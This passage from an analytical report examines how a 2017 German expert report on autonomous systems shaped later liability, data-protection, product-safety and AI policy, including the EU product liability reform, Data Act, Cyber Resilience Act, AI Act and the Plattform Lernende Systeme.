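If Müller's car came onto the market after 8 December 2026, the court would presume a defect, because a parking system that drives into a stationary car without braking has very probably malfunctioned in an obvious way. The manufacturer would then have to disprove the defect or pay. The 500-euro deduction would no longer apply, so the owner of the parked car could recover the full 3,000 euros. The owner would still do better to claim from Müller's insurer, which pays without any argument about defects. The insurer would benefit most from the change, since it would have a better chance of recovering the money from the manufacturer. Müller still could not use product liability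 for the dents in his own car, because the law excludes damage to the defective product itself.

In this case the directive achieves nearly the same result as the reversed burden of proof in chapter 8. It helps the injured person less when the car's behaviour might have been correct. Martha was injured when the mobility provider's car taking the Müllers home swerved to avoid a drunk pedestrian, but nothing had obviously malfunctioned. Under the directive she would have to show that a defect was at least likely, whereas a full reversal would have required the manufacturer to prove that there was none. However, the directive applies to nearly all products, while the experts proposed the reversal only for autonomous vehicles.

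In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over somebody's fault in using or supplying AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a person's fault and what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal matters little for cars, since the keeper is liable regardless of fault, but more where an operator who is not strictly liable has, for instance, neglected to maintain a delivery robot.

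### Objections from industry

The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) objected to the government's bill in March 2026, arguing that the provisions on evidence and the burden of proof went further than the directive required and would cause disproportionate bureaucracy. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK also predicted that people would become more willing to sue. The reform also removes the old act's 85-million-euro ceiling on liability for deaths and injuries. This adds to the concern, because an error in widely used software could injure many people, and a small supplier may struggle to insure against that.

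The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since the evidence may include source code or test results that competitors would like to see. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and requires courts to protect confidential information. If DIHK was right that the German bill went further than the directive, German courts would have to interpret the stricter provisions narrowly, because the directive generally forbids member states to adopt stricter rules within its scope.

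Smaller firms were worried because a customer whose new heating control fails will usually turn first to the local business that installed it. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, therefore asked for the law to state that a business does not normally become a product's manufacturer by installing, maintaining or repairing it.

None of these objections makes a good case for returning to the old burden of proof. If a manufacturer cannot explain why its own car failed to brake, the owner of the parked car cannot either. The directive also keeps a defence that favours innovative companies. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. With learning systems, courts will have to decide when an unforeseen error was also impossible to discover.

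### Factories and the worker who takes over

For factories, the experts thought it would probably be enough at first to make the operator strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. This would have needed new legislation, which Germany has not passed, though the experts wrote as if existing law already allowed it. German law imposes strict liability only for particular dangers, such as cars, railways and certain industrial plants, and a company that runs an assembly robot is generally liable only for fault. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission left it out of its own proposal on AI liability, which it later withdrew.

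The gap is less serious for workers. If a robot injured Martha at work, statutory accident insurance would pay regardless of fault, and she normally could not sue her employer unless the employer had acted intentionally. Strict operator liability would mainly help outsiders, such as a visitor to the factory or a neighbouring company. The new product liability law does not help the neighbouring company either, because it excludes property used only for business.

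When a machine hands control back to a worker, responsibility for the next decision may pass to that person too. The experts raised but did not answer the questions of who determines the moment of the handover and whether the operator, the owner, the software designer or the employee would be liable. German labour courts already limit what employees owe their employers for mistakes at work. Employees usually owe nothing for slight negligence, but often owe the full damage for gross negligence. These rules protect a worker who has only a second to react, but they do not settle how much the manufacturer should pay for a badly timed handover.

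The 2017 road traffic act is clearer about cars. Drivers must take over without delay when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive the car properly. A driver who did everything required can rebut the presumption of fault, but the keeper's insurer still compensates the victim.

### Updates for a smart lock

Defects can also arise years after a sale. In another story from chapter 8, the Müllers bought an electronic access system for their house five years ago from a Californian start-up. A multinational has since bought the company, mainly for its engineers' knowledge, and has stopped supplying updates. Instructions for attacking the system are circulating online. The family can no longer rely on the lock, though it may still be mechanically sound.

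The experts wanted suppliers to be obliged to keep such systems working and secure for longer, noting that people expect building equipment to last ten years or more. They also wanted suppliers to back these guarantees with financial security in case a company failed. Common technical standards would let the family replace the lock without replacing everything connected to it.

German sales law has met part of this demand since January 2022, when rules implementing two EU directives of 2019 took effect. A business that sells a consumer a product with digital elements must ensure that the buyer receives the updates, including security updates, needed to keep it in conformity with the contract. The duty lasts as long as the buyer can reasonably expect given the product's type and purpose. Five years seems modest for a lock built into a house, but the law sets no fixed period for a one-off purchase.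 The duty also falls on the seller, and a local dealer cannot write updates for a lock from California.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, places duties directly on manufacturers. The main ones apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life, and manufacturers must tell buyers the end date at the time of purchase. These rules are more precise than anything in the 2017 report, but they cover only security. The experts also wanted products to keep working, and the act doesn't require the financial guarantees they asked for. A manufacturer that closes down must warn users and the authorities, but the updates may still stop. Cars fall under separate vehicle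 rules on cybersecurity and updates.

The new product liability law adds a financial incentive. As Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while it controls the software. Under the old law, a manufacturer could often defend itself by showing that the product did not have the defect when first sold. Chapter 8 treated updates mainly as a matter of warranty, so the reform goes further than the experts proposed.

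### Accident records and privacy

Reconstructing an accident like Müller's requires data. The experts therefore called for a duty to document the decisions of autonomous systems, especially those that learn, because their software may have changed between the factory and the accident. They also saw a danger in such records, because nearly all the data in a car depends on how somebody drives or uses it and can reveal details of that person's life. They did not want digital vehicles to become a pretext for automated traffic policing everywhere, and they insisted that drivers and keepers must not be forced to incriminate themselves. They suggested that new neutral bodies might be needed to manage vehicle data.

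The 2017 act requires a much smaller record. A highly automated car has to store the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident, and people with a legal claim arising from the accident can obtain it. The data shows whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system acted as it did. The act also lets the authorities that punish traffic offences request the data. The data can clear a driver who was not steering at the time, but it can also incriminate one who was, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' position.

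For driverless vehicles, the 2021 act requires a record of many more items, including speed, acceleration, software version and commands received from outside. The record could show whether Müller's car had received a braking command or was running outdated software, but it would not give the full account of the system's decisions that the experts wanted. Neither act created a neutral body to hold the data. The 2021 act allows the Federal Motor Transport Authority to collect it to monitor safety.

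The privacy problem is just as acute at home. The police suspect the Müllers' son Max of spraying graffiti on a train. He claims he was at home, so they demand the smart home's records. In Chapter 8, the experts left open whether the police should get them, but called for rules on access and storage to be set before a system goes into use. They also wanted users to be able to withdraw consent and have old data deleted. They doubted that consent forms protect people effectively and preferred technical defaults. In their example of a four-level scheme, a household could keep all its data at home, release it only in emergencies, share it in a form that reveals nothing about individuals, or share everything. A single choice would apply to every device, including those guests bring.

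The eighth recommendation includes little of this detail. It calls for reviewing the rules on data and resolving the conflict between privacy and data exchange, but does not specify which should take priority.

### Who owns the data?

The experts give several answers to this question. According to the summary, data should in principle belong to whoever created it, unless a contract provides otherwise. In the section on smart homes, they assign ownership and control to the system's operator. Later in chapter 8, they only suggest that the law might introduce ownership of machine data. In Müller's case, "whoever created it" could mean Müller, who started the parking function, or the manufacturer, whose sensors recorded the journey. The contract exception would probably favour the manufacturer, which writes the terms.

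The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates and lets them pass it on to others, such as a repair shop. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it may use non-personal data from the product. Personal data remains subject to the General Data Protection Regulation. The Act creates no general ownership right and so departs from the experts' idea of ownership, but it serves much of the same purpose. It also avoids having to name a single owner for data that several parties helped to produce.

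Müller could use the Data Act to request the sensor data from his parking manoeuvre and give it to his insurer. The right covers raw and lightly processed data, but generally not the results that the manufacturer's software derives from it. The data might therefore show that the sensors had registered the parked car, but not why the system failed to brake. To find out why, the insurer would probably have to ask a court to order disclosure under the new product liability law.

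## From the report to German AI policy, 2017 to 2026

The changes in liability and data law came mostly from the EU, but the expert forum addressed its main request, a strategic future project on autonomous systems, to the German government. Existing programmes, such as Industrie 4.0, were to take up the more detailed proposals from the individual chapters. The government responded within months with an advisory platform rather than the priority programme the experts wanted.

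### A future project under a new name

According to the Plattform Lernende Systeme, the research minister, Johanna Wanka, promised at CeBIT in March 2017 that her ministry would launch a platform to advance the work quickly and would shortly set up a future project. By June the platform and the project had become one. In *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, his slides for a conference of the German Ethics Council, Kagermann (2017) gave the result of the forum's work as the future project "Lernende Systeme" (learning systems), and he told the audience that it was a platform at the research ministry.

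The new name no longer included the word "autonomous". According to the transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017), the council's chairman, Peter Dabrock, opened the same conference by asking whether anyone who adopted the term uncritically had already walked into a trap. His objection cannot explain the change, since Kagermann's slide already carried the new name. The subject soon widened again. In a flyer of May 2018, the Plattform Lernende Systeme (2018) called itself the platform for artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence includes much software that does not control vehicles or robots, so the physical dangers that had occupied the expert forum became one topic among many.

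The label "future project" did not last either. In September 2018 the government reorganised the High-Tech Strategy around twelve "missions", one of which was to bring AI into use. The platform continued after the reorganisation.

The founding of the Plattform Lernende Systeme is the best documented link between the report and later policy. In a press release on its 2020 progress report, the platform stated that the ministry had founded it at the suggestion of the expert forum and acatech. Its *Fortschrittsbericht 2022* credited the High-Tech Forum and acatech, and its *Fortschrittsbericht 2024 2025* credited only acatech. The most likely reason for the change is that few readers would still have known what the expert forum was. But the shorter version omits the many companies, institutes and associations that had worked on the proposal, and credits it to the organisation that now runs the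 platform's office.

### Who runs the platform

In an early statement of its purpose, the Plattform Lernende Systeme undertook to bring together experts from research, business, politics and civil society to discuss the opportunities of learning systems and the legal, ethical and security questions they raise. It began with seven working groups:

- technological enablers and data science
- work, training and human-machine interaction
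- IT security, privacy, law and ethics
- new business models
- mobility
- health and care
- hostile environments

The first group took its name from "Technologische Wegbereiter", the technology chapter of the 2017 report. The topics of transport and hostile environments also carried over almost unchanged. Smart homes no longer had their own group. A new group covered health, which had belonged to a different expert forum.

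Some people from the expert forum also took roles in the platform. Jürgen Beyerer, who had led the forum's group on hostile environments, led the platform's group on the same subject with Frank Kirchner of DFKI. Wolfgang Wahlster joined the steering committee. According to acatech's *Lernende Systeme*, its other members included managers from Continental, Infineon, Bosch and Accenture, and Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist from Tübingen. The co-chairs in 2020 were the research minister, Anja Karliczek, and acatech's president, Karl-Heinz Streibich, according to their foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Fortschrittsbericht 2020*.

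The ministry funds the Plattform Lernende Systeme and appointed the members of the steering committee, which sets the platform's content and strategic direction. The platform is therefore less independent than it suggests when it describes itself as an independent broker, although its working groups can still reach conclusions the ministry dislikes.

The Plattform Lernende Systeme was still active in 2026, with nearly 200 members according to its latest progress report. Acatech's president, Claudia Eckert, chaired the steering committee's 17th meeting on 22 June, and the research minister, Dorothee Bär, attended. The Plattform Lernende Systeme (2026) reported that they discussed the AI roadmap in the High-Tech Agenda, the government's current innovation strategy. The government had published the first version of its technology roadmaps in May, according to the Bundesbericht Forschung und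 Innovation (2026). Members may have contributed to the AI roadmap earlier, but the June meeting could affect only later versions.

The platform was also supposed to meet the first of the eight recommendations, the public dialogue. In January 2018 Kagermann told traffic lawyers in Goslar that dialogue with the public was critical to settling the ethical and legal questions, and that the Plattform Lernende Systeme promoted it. But the participants were experts. idw's *KI & WIR* (2025) announced a platform conference in Berlin in September 2025, where the research ministry's state secretary was to talk with the heads of acatech and the German Research Foundation and a manager from SAP. Such discussions provide useful policy advice, but they are much narrower than the broad debate the forum had called for.

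### The Ethics Council's conference

Brigitte Bührlen, who chaired a foundation for people caring for relatives, had anticipated the problem at the Ethics Council's conference on 21 June 2017. Speaking from the audience, she asked whom the speakers meant by "we". She said the people in the room were a fairly intellectual minority and asked how the message would reach the other 80 million or so.

Kagermann, who had presented the forum's findings in the first lecture, proposed introducing autonomous systems one use at a time and checking the benefits and risks of each. If the third or fourth use turned out not to work, it would have to be rejected, but the whole undertaking could continue. His proposal allowed more readily for rejecting a use than the first recommendation did. The procedure is sensible and would have improved the report, although he did not say who would make the decision.

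He was also more cautious about learning than the report's definition of autonomy suggests. For the time being, he advised against letting cars keep learning while in use where safety was at stake, because a car might unlearn a rule that a test had confirmed.

Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist in Kaiserslautern, replied with an example from American courts, where software estimates whether a suspect will reoffend. Its makers derive the rules from data on earlier offenders, and one question is whether the suspect's parents, siblings or partner have ever been in prison. People choose the data, the method and the way results feed back into the system, so the software can be as subjective as they are. Zweig wanted a supervisory body that had democratic legitimacy but was kept at a distance from government. She also wanted society to agree on the smallest set of systems that needed control,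 to spare companies unnecessary work.

Her example also shows a gap in the report's rule that a system must not discriminate against any group. The software's maker considered it fair because people with the same score reoffended equally often, whatever their skin colour. Critics objected that it wrongly classed black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Zweig pointed out that a system cannot in general satisfy both standards.

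A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 50 people in one group of 100 will reoffend, and 20 in another group of 100. In each group, the software finds 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of its warnings are correct. In the first group, it issues 50 warnings and 20 are wrong, so it wrongly labels 40 percent of the 50 people who will not reoffend. In the second, it issues 20 warnings and eight are wrong, so it wrongly labels 10 percent of the 80 people who will not reoffend. A warning is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one in the first. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and the experts' rule gives no guidance on that choice.

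The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a former federal culture minister, challenged the forum's view of traffic. In his theses for the Deutscher Ethikrat conference folder *Autonome Systeme Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017), he argued that only persons can bear responsibility, because responsibility presupposes intentions. He also argued that ethical decisions can be programmed only within narrow limits, because moral judgement involves rights and obligations that cannot be reduced to maximising a single value, some dilemmas have no right answer, and German constitutional law forbids weighing lives against each other. He therefore wanted drivers of private cars to keep final responsibility. He considered fully autonomous traffic conceivable in several decades, but probably only as a form of public transport.

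Nida-Rümelin thought that assistance systems could provide all the safety benefits in the meantime. This is the weakest part of his case, because a driver who has little to do tends to stop paying attention, and an assistance system is no use to somebody who cannot drive at all. His argument about responsibility is stronger, but it does not require a driver, since the people at a manufacturer or operator can answer for a machine. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, made the related point in the same folder that the law does not address machines at all, only the people and companies that make, sell and use them.

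Johanna Kardel of the consumer federation vzbv spoke about smart electricity meters, which the government hoped would become the gateway to the connected home. According to Deutscher Ethikrat, she said that only 8 percent of consumers knew exactly what these meters were, and that households could not refuse one if the law or the meter operator required it. Most would pay more at first, because the variable tariffs that were supposed to save them money did not yet exist. Smart meters make few decisions, but requiring households to take this first step towards the connected home fits poorly with the forum's insistence on consent. For systems that do make decisions, Kardel wanted an emergency stop that leaves the user in control, and quality checks on some algorithms after they enter use.

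Michael Decker, a Karlsruhe researcher who studies the consequences of technology, warned that residents of smart homes might start serving their houses. He recalled the automatic blinds in his parents' home, which closed too early in autumn. At first the family got up to raise them, but later they stayed seated and turned on the light. He also mentioned two reviews from 2017 of technology that helps older people live at home, both of which reached rather restrained conclusions about its results. The forum had based its hopes for smart homes partly on this technology.

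Some of these replies came from people with links to the forum or its report. Kardel had been a member of the forum, Decker referred to a case that "we" had discussed there, and the Hightech-Forum report cites Dabrock in connection with its basic safety rules. The sharpest disagreement came from Zweig and Nida-Rümelin.

### A study of Germany's position

The expert forum had asked for a market study that would review existing analyses and cover market trends and forecasts. In February 2018 acatech, DFKI and the Fraunhofer Institute for Mechatronic Systems Design published a study that seems to match this request, but the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which reports to the government every year on German research and innovation, had ordered it for its own 2018 report.

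The study compared Germany with other countries, according to acatech's *Study for the EFI report* (2018). The three institutions found Germany well placed overall, with a well-developed technological base and a ready flow of knowledge from research institutes to companies. They also found weaknesses in interdisciplinary design and in integrating components into complete systems, and a risk that Germany would depend on others for AI. They warned that concentrating on individual fields of application and particular technologies could cause problems. The warning matters because an autonomous machine depends on how well its parts work together, and German companies were increasingly specialising in single components.

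acatech presented the study as an assessment of technological strengths, which is only half of what the forum had requested. A country can be good at making sensors and still sell few robots. Two of the three institutions had also helped produce the 2017 report, which had already declared Germany's chances good. Their criticism of system integration makes the study more credible, but an outside assessor would have been a better choice. The study also favoured an integrated funding policy, and in that connection acatech pointed to the platform that acatech itself coordinates.

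### The other requests

Many of the forum's other proposals resemble later laws and programmes. In some cases, the evidence for a link is a statement by someone involved or the fact that some people worked on both the proposals and the later policies. In others, the only evidence is the similarity itself.

| Request in the 2017 report | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic future project | Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2017 | Stated by the minister and the platform |
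| Robots for hostile environments | Two competence centres, 2018 | Stated by Kagermann; same people and institutions |
| Market study | Study for the EFI, 2018 | Same institutions, different client |
| Expertise in machine learning | Federal AI strategy, 2018 | Similar aims; a role for the platform |
| Standardisation roadmap | AI roadmap by DIN and DKE, 2020 | Same person in charge |
| Experimental clauses | Test permits for vehicles, 2021; sandbox bill, 2024 | Similarity only |
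| Review of the Machinery Directive | EU Machinery Regulation, 2023 | Similarity only |
| Conformity assessment covering law and ethics | EU AI Act, 2024 | Similarity only |

The robots for hostile environments are an unusual case, because the ministry called for proposals in 2016, before the final report existed. The forum had expected these robots to win more public acceptance than any other autonomous system, since nobody wants a person to defuse a bomb if a machine can do it, so it saw them as a good place to start. Kagermann told the Ethics Council that the ministry had set up its programme for that reason. He may well be right, since ministry officials took part in the forum, but as the forum's spokesman he was not a neutral source.

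Two centres emerged from the call in 2018. ROBDEKON develops robots for decontaminating land and dismantling nuclear plants, and initially received 12 million euros over four years. Fraunhofer IOSB, Beyerer's institute, coordinates it. The German Rescue Robotics Centre in Dortmund grew out of work by the city's fire service, whose research institute had also been represented in the expert forum. In 2021 its team took robots and drones to an industrial fire in Berlin and to the floods in western Germany. These centres are probably the most tangible result of the forum's discussions. They also benefited institutions that had helped write the report, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists.

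### The AI strategy and the standards roadmap

The federal government adopted its AI strategy in November 2018, promising 3 billion euros by 2025 and at least 100 new professorships, and giving the Plattform Lernende Systeme a continuing role. An update in December 2020 raised the total to 5 billion. The research ministry followed with an action plan in 2023, and in July 2025 the government made AI one of six key technologies in its High-Tech Agenda. It now wants AI to generate a tenth of economic output by 2030.

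The professorships address a weakness that Kagermann had described more bluntly in June 2017 than the report did. He said Germany was good at sensors and actuators but had to catch up in machine learning. The strategy had other causes as well, and Germany would very probably have had one without the expert forum. China had announced its own strategy in 2017, France had presented one in March 2018, and the German coalition agreement of early 2018 already promised more money for AI.

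The forum's influence is easier to trace in standardisation. In May 2017 the whole Hightech-Forum endorsed the proposal for a roadmap towards common standards and interfaces, and the AI strategy included a similar plan. DIN, the German standards institute, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical and information technology, published the first edition of the roadmap in November 2020 and a second in December 2022. Wahlster, whose working group had written the technology chapter of the 2017 report, led the steering group. The roadmap covers AI in general, including software for medicine and finance, so it is broader than the forum's proposal. It focuses less on the forum's particular concern, making machine parts from many suppliers work together safely.

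### Trying things out under relaxed rules

The expert forum suggested experimental clauses because autonomous systems would arrive gradually. These clauses would apply for a limited time and require the consent of those directly involved. Getting consent is feasible in a factory, where everyone who meets the robot can be asked, but hardly on a public road, where a test vehicle also meets pedestrians who have not consented.

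The 2021 act on autonomous driving lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority permit trials of functions still under development, and relies on official approval instead of consent. A general law took longer. The economics ministry adopted a strategy for regulatory sandboxes (Reallabore) in December 2018, and in November 2024 the cabinet approved a bill to make them easier to set up and to help lawmakers learn from the results. The coalition collapsed that month and the bill lapsed. The EU's AI Act separately requires every member state to provide at least one AI sandbox.

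Sandboxes were a popular idea at the time, and the High-Tech Forum recommended them in May 2017 as one of several instruments for general innovation policy. No evidence links the later measures to the expert forum in particular.

### European rules for machines and AI

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive, which the experts had wanted reviewed. It sets requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for machines that share a workspace with people. If a safety function relies on machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an independent body must assess it, not just the manufacturer. This goes well beyond the review the experts had requested. However, the European Commission had plenty of reasons to revise a law from 2006, and it published its own evaluation of the directive in 2018.

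The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. For high-risk systems it requires human oversight, automatic records and a conformity assessment, all of which have counterparts in the 2017 report. It also follows the approach Zweig had recommended, strict control for a limited set of systems. These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers in Brussels drew on expert groups and consultations from all over Europe, many of which would have arrived at similar rules because they had similar concerns about these systems.

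### How much influence did acatech have?

Acatech says it suggested the platform and the ministry founded it. This account is true but incomplete, and the continuity of people and offices supports it. But most of the evidence comes from organisations that gain from appearing influential. The main exception is Wanka's announcement at CeBIT, in which she, as minister, linked the platform to the forum's recommendations.

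The sociologists Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, of TU Dortmund, treat AI as a technology that attracts large promises and fears. They conclude from earlier waves of enthusiasm that neither will fully come true. Their conclusion is a fair warning about the trillion-euro forecasts that accompanied the report. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Wandel des Innovationssystems*, Hirsch-Kreinsen argues that AI brings its own way of innovating, which only partly fits Germany's strongly industrial innovation system and pushes that system to change.

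His thesis challenges the report's central assumption that Germany would lead because it was already strong in automation, sensors and mechanical engineering. If Hirsch-Kreinsen is right, advice from established companies and institutes will tend to favour the kinds of AI that suit them and may neglect the changes that AI requires elsewhere. This is a reasonable concern given who sat on the expert forum and the platform's steering committee, though it does not prove that different advisers would have produced a different policy.

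The research ministry, which accepted the proposal for a platform, had also commissioned the expert forum's advice and helped to shape it. The government had appointed the High-Tech Forum, and three ministry officials took part in the expert forum.
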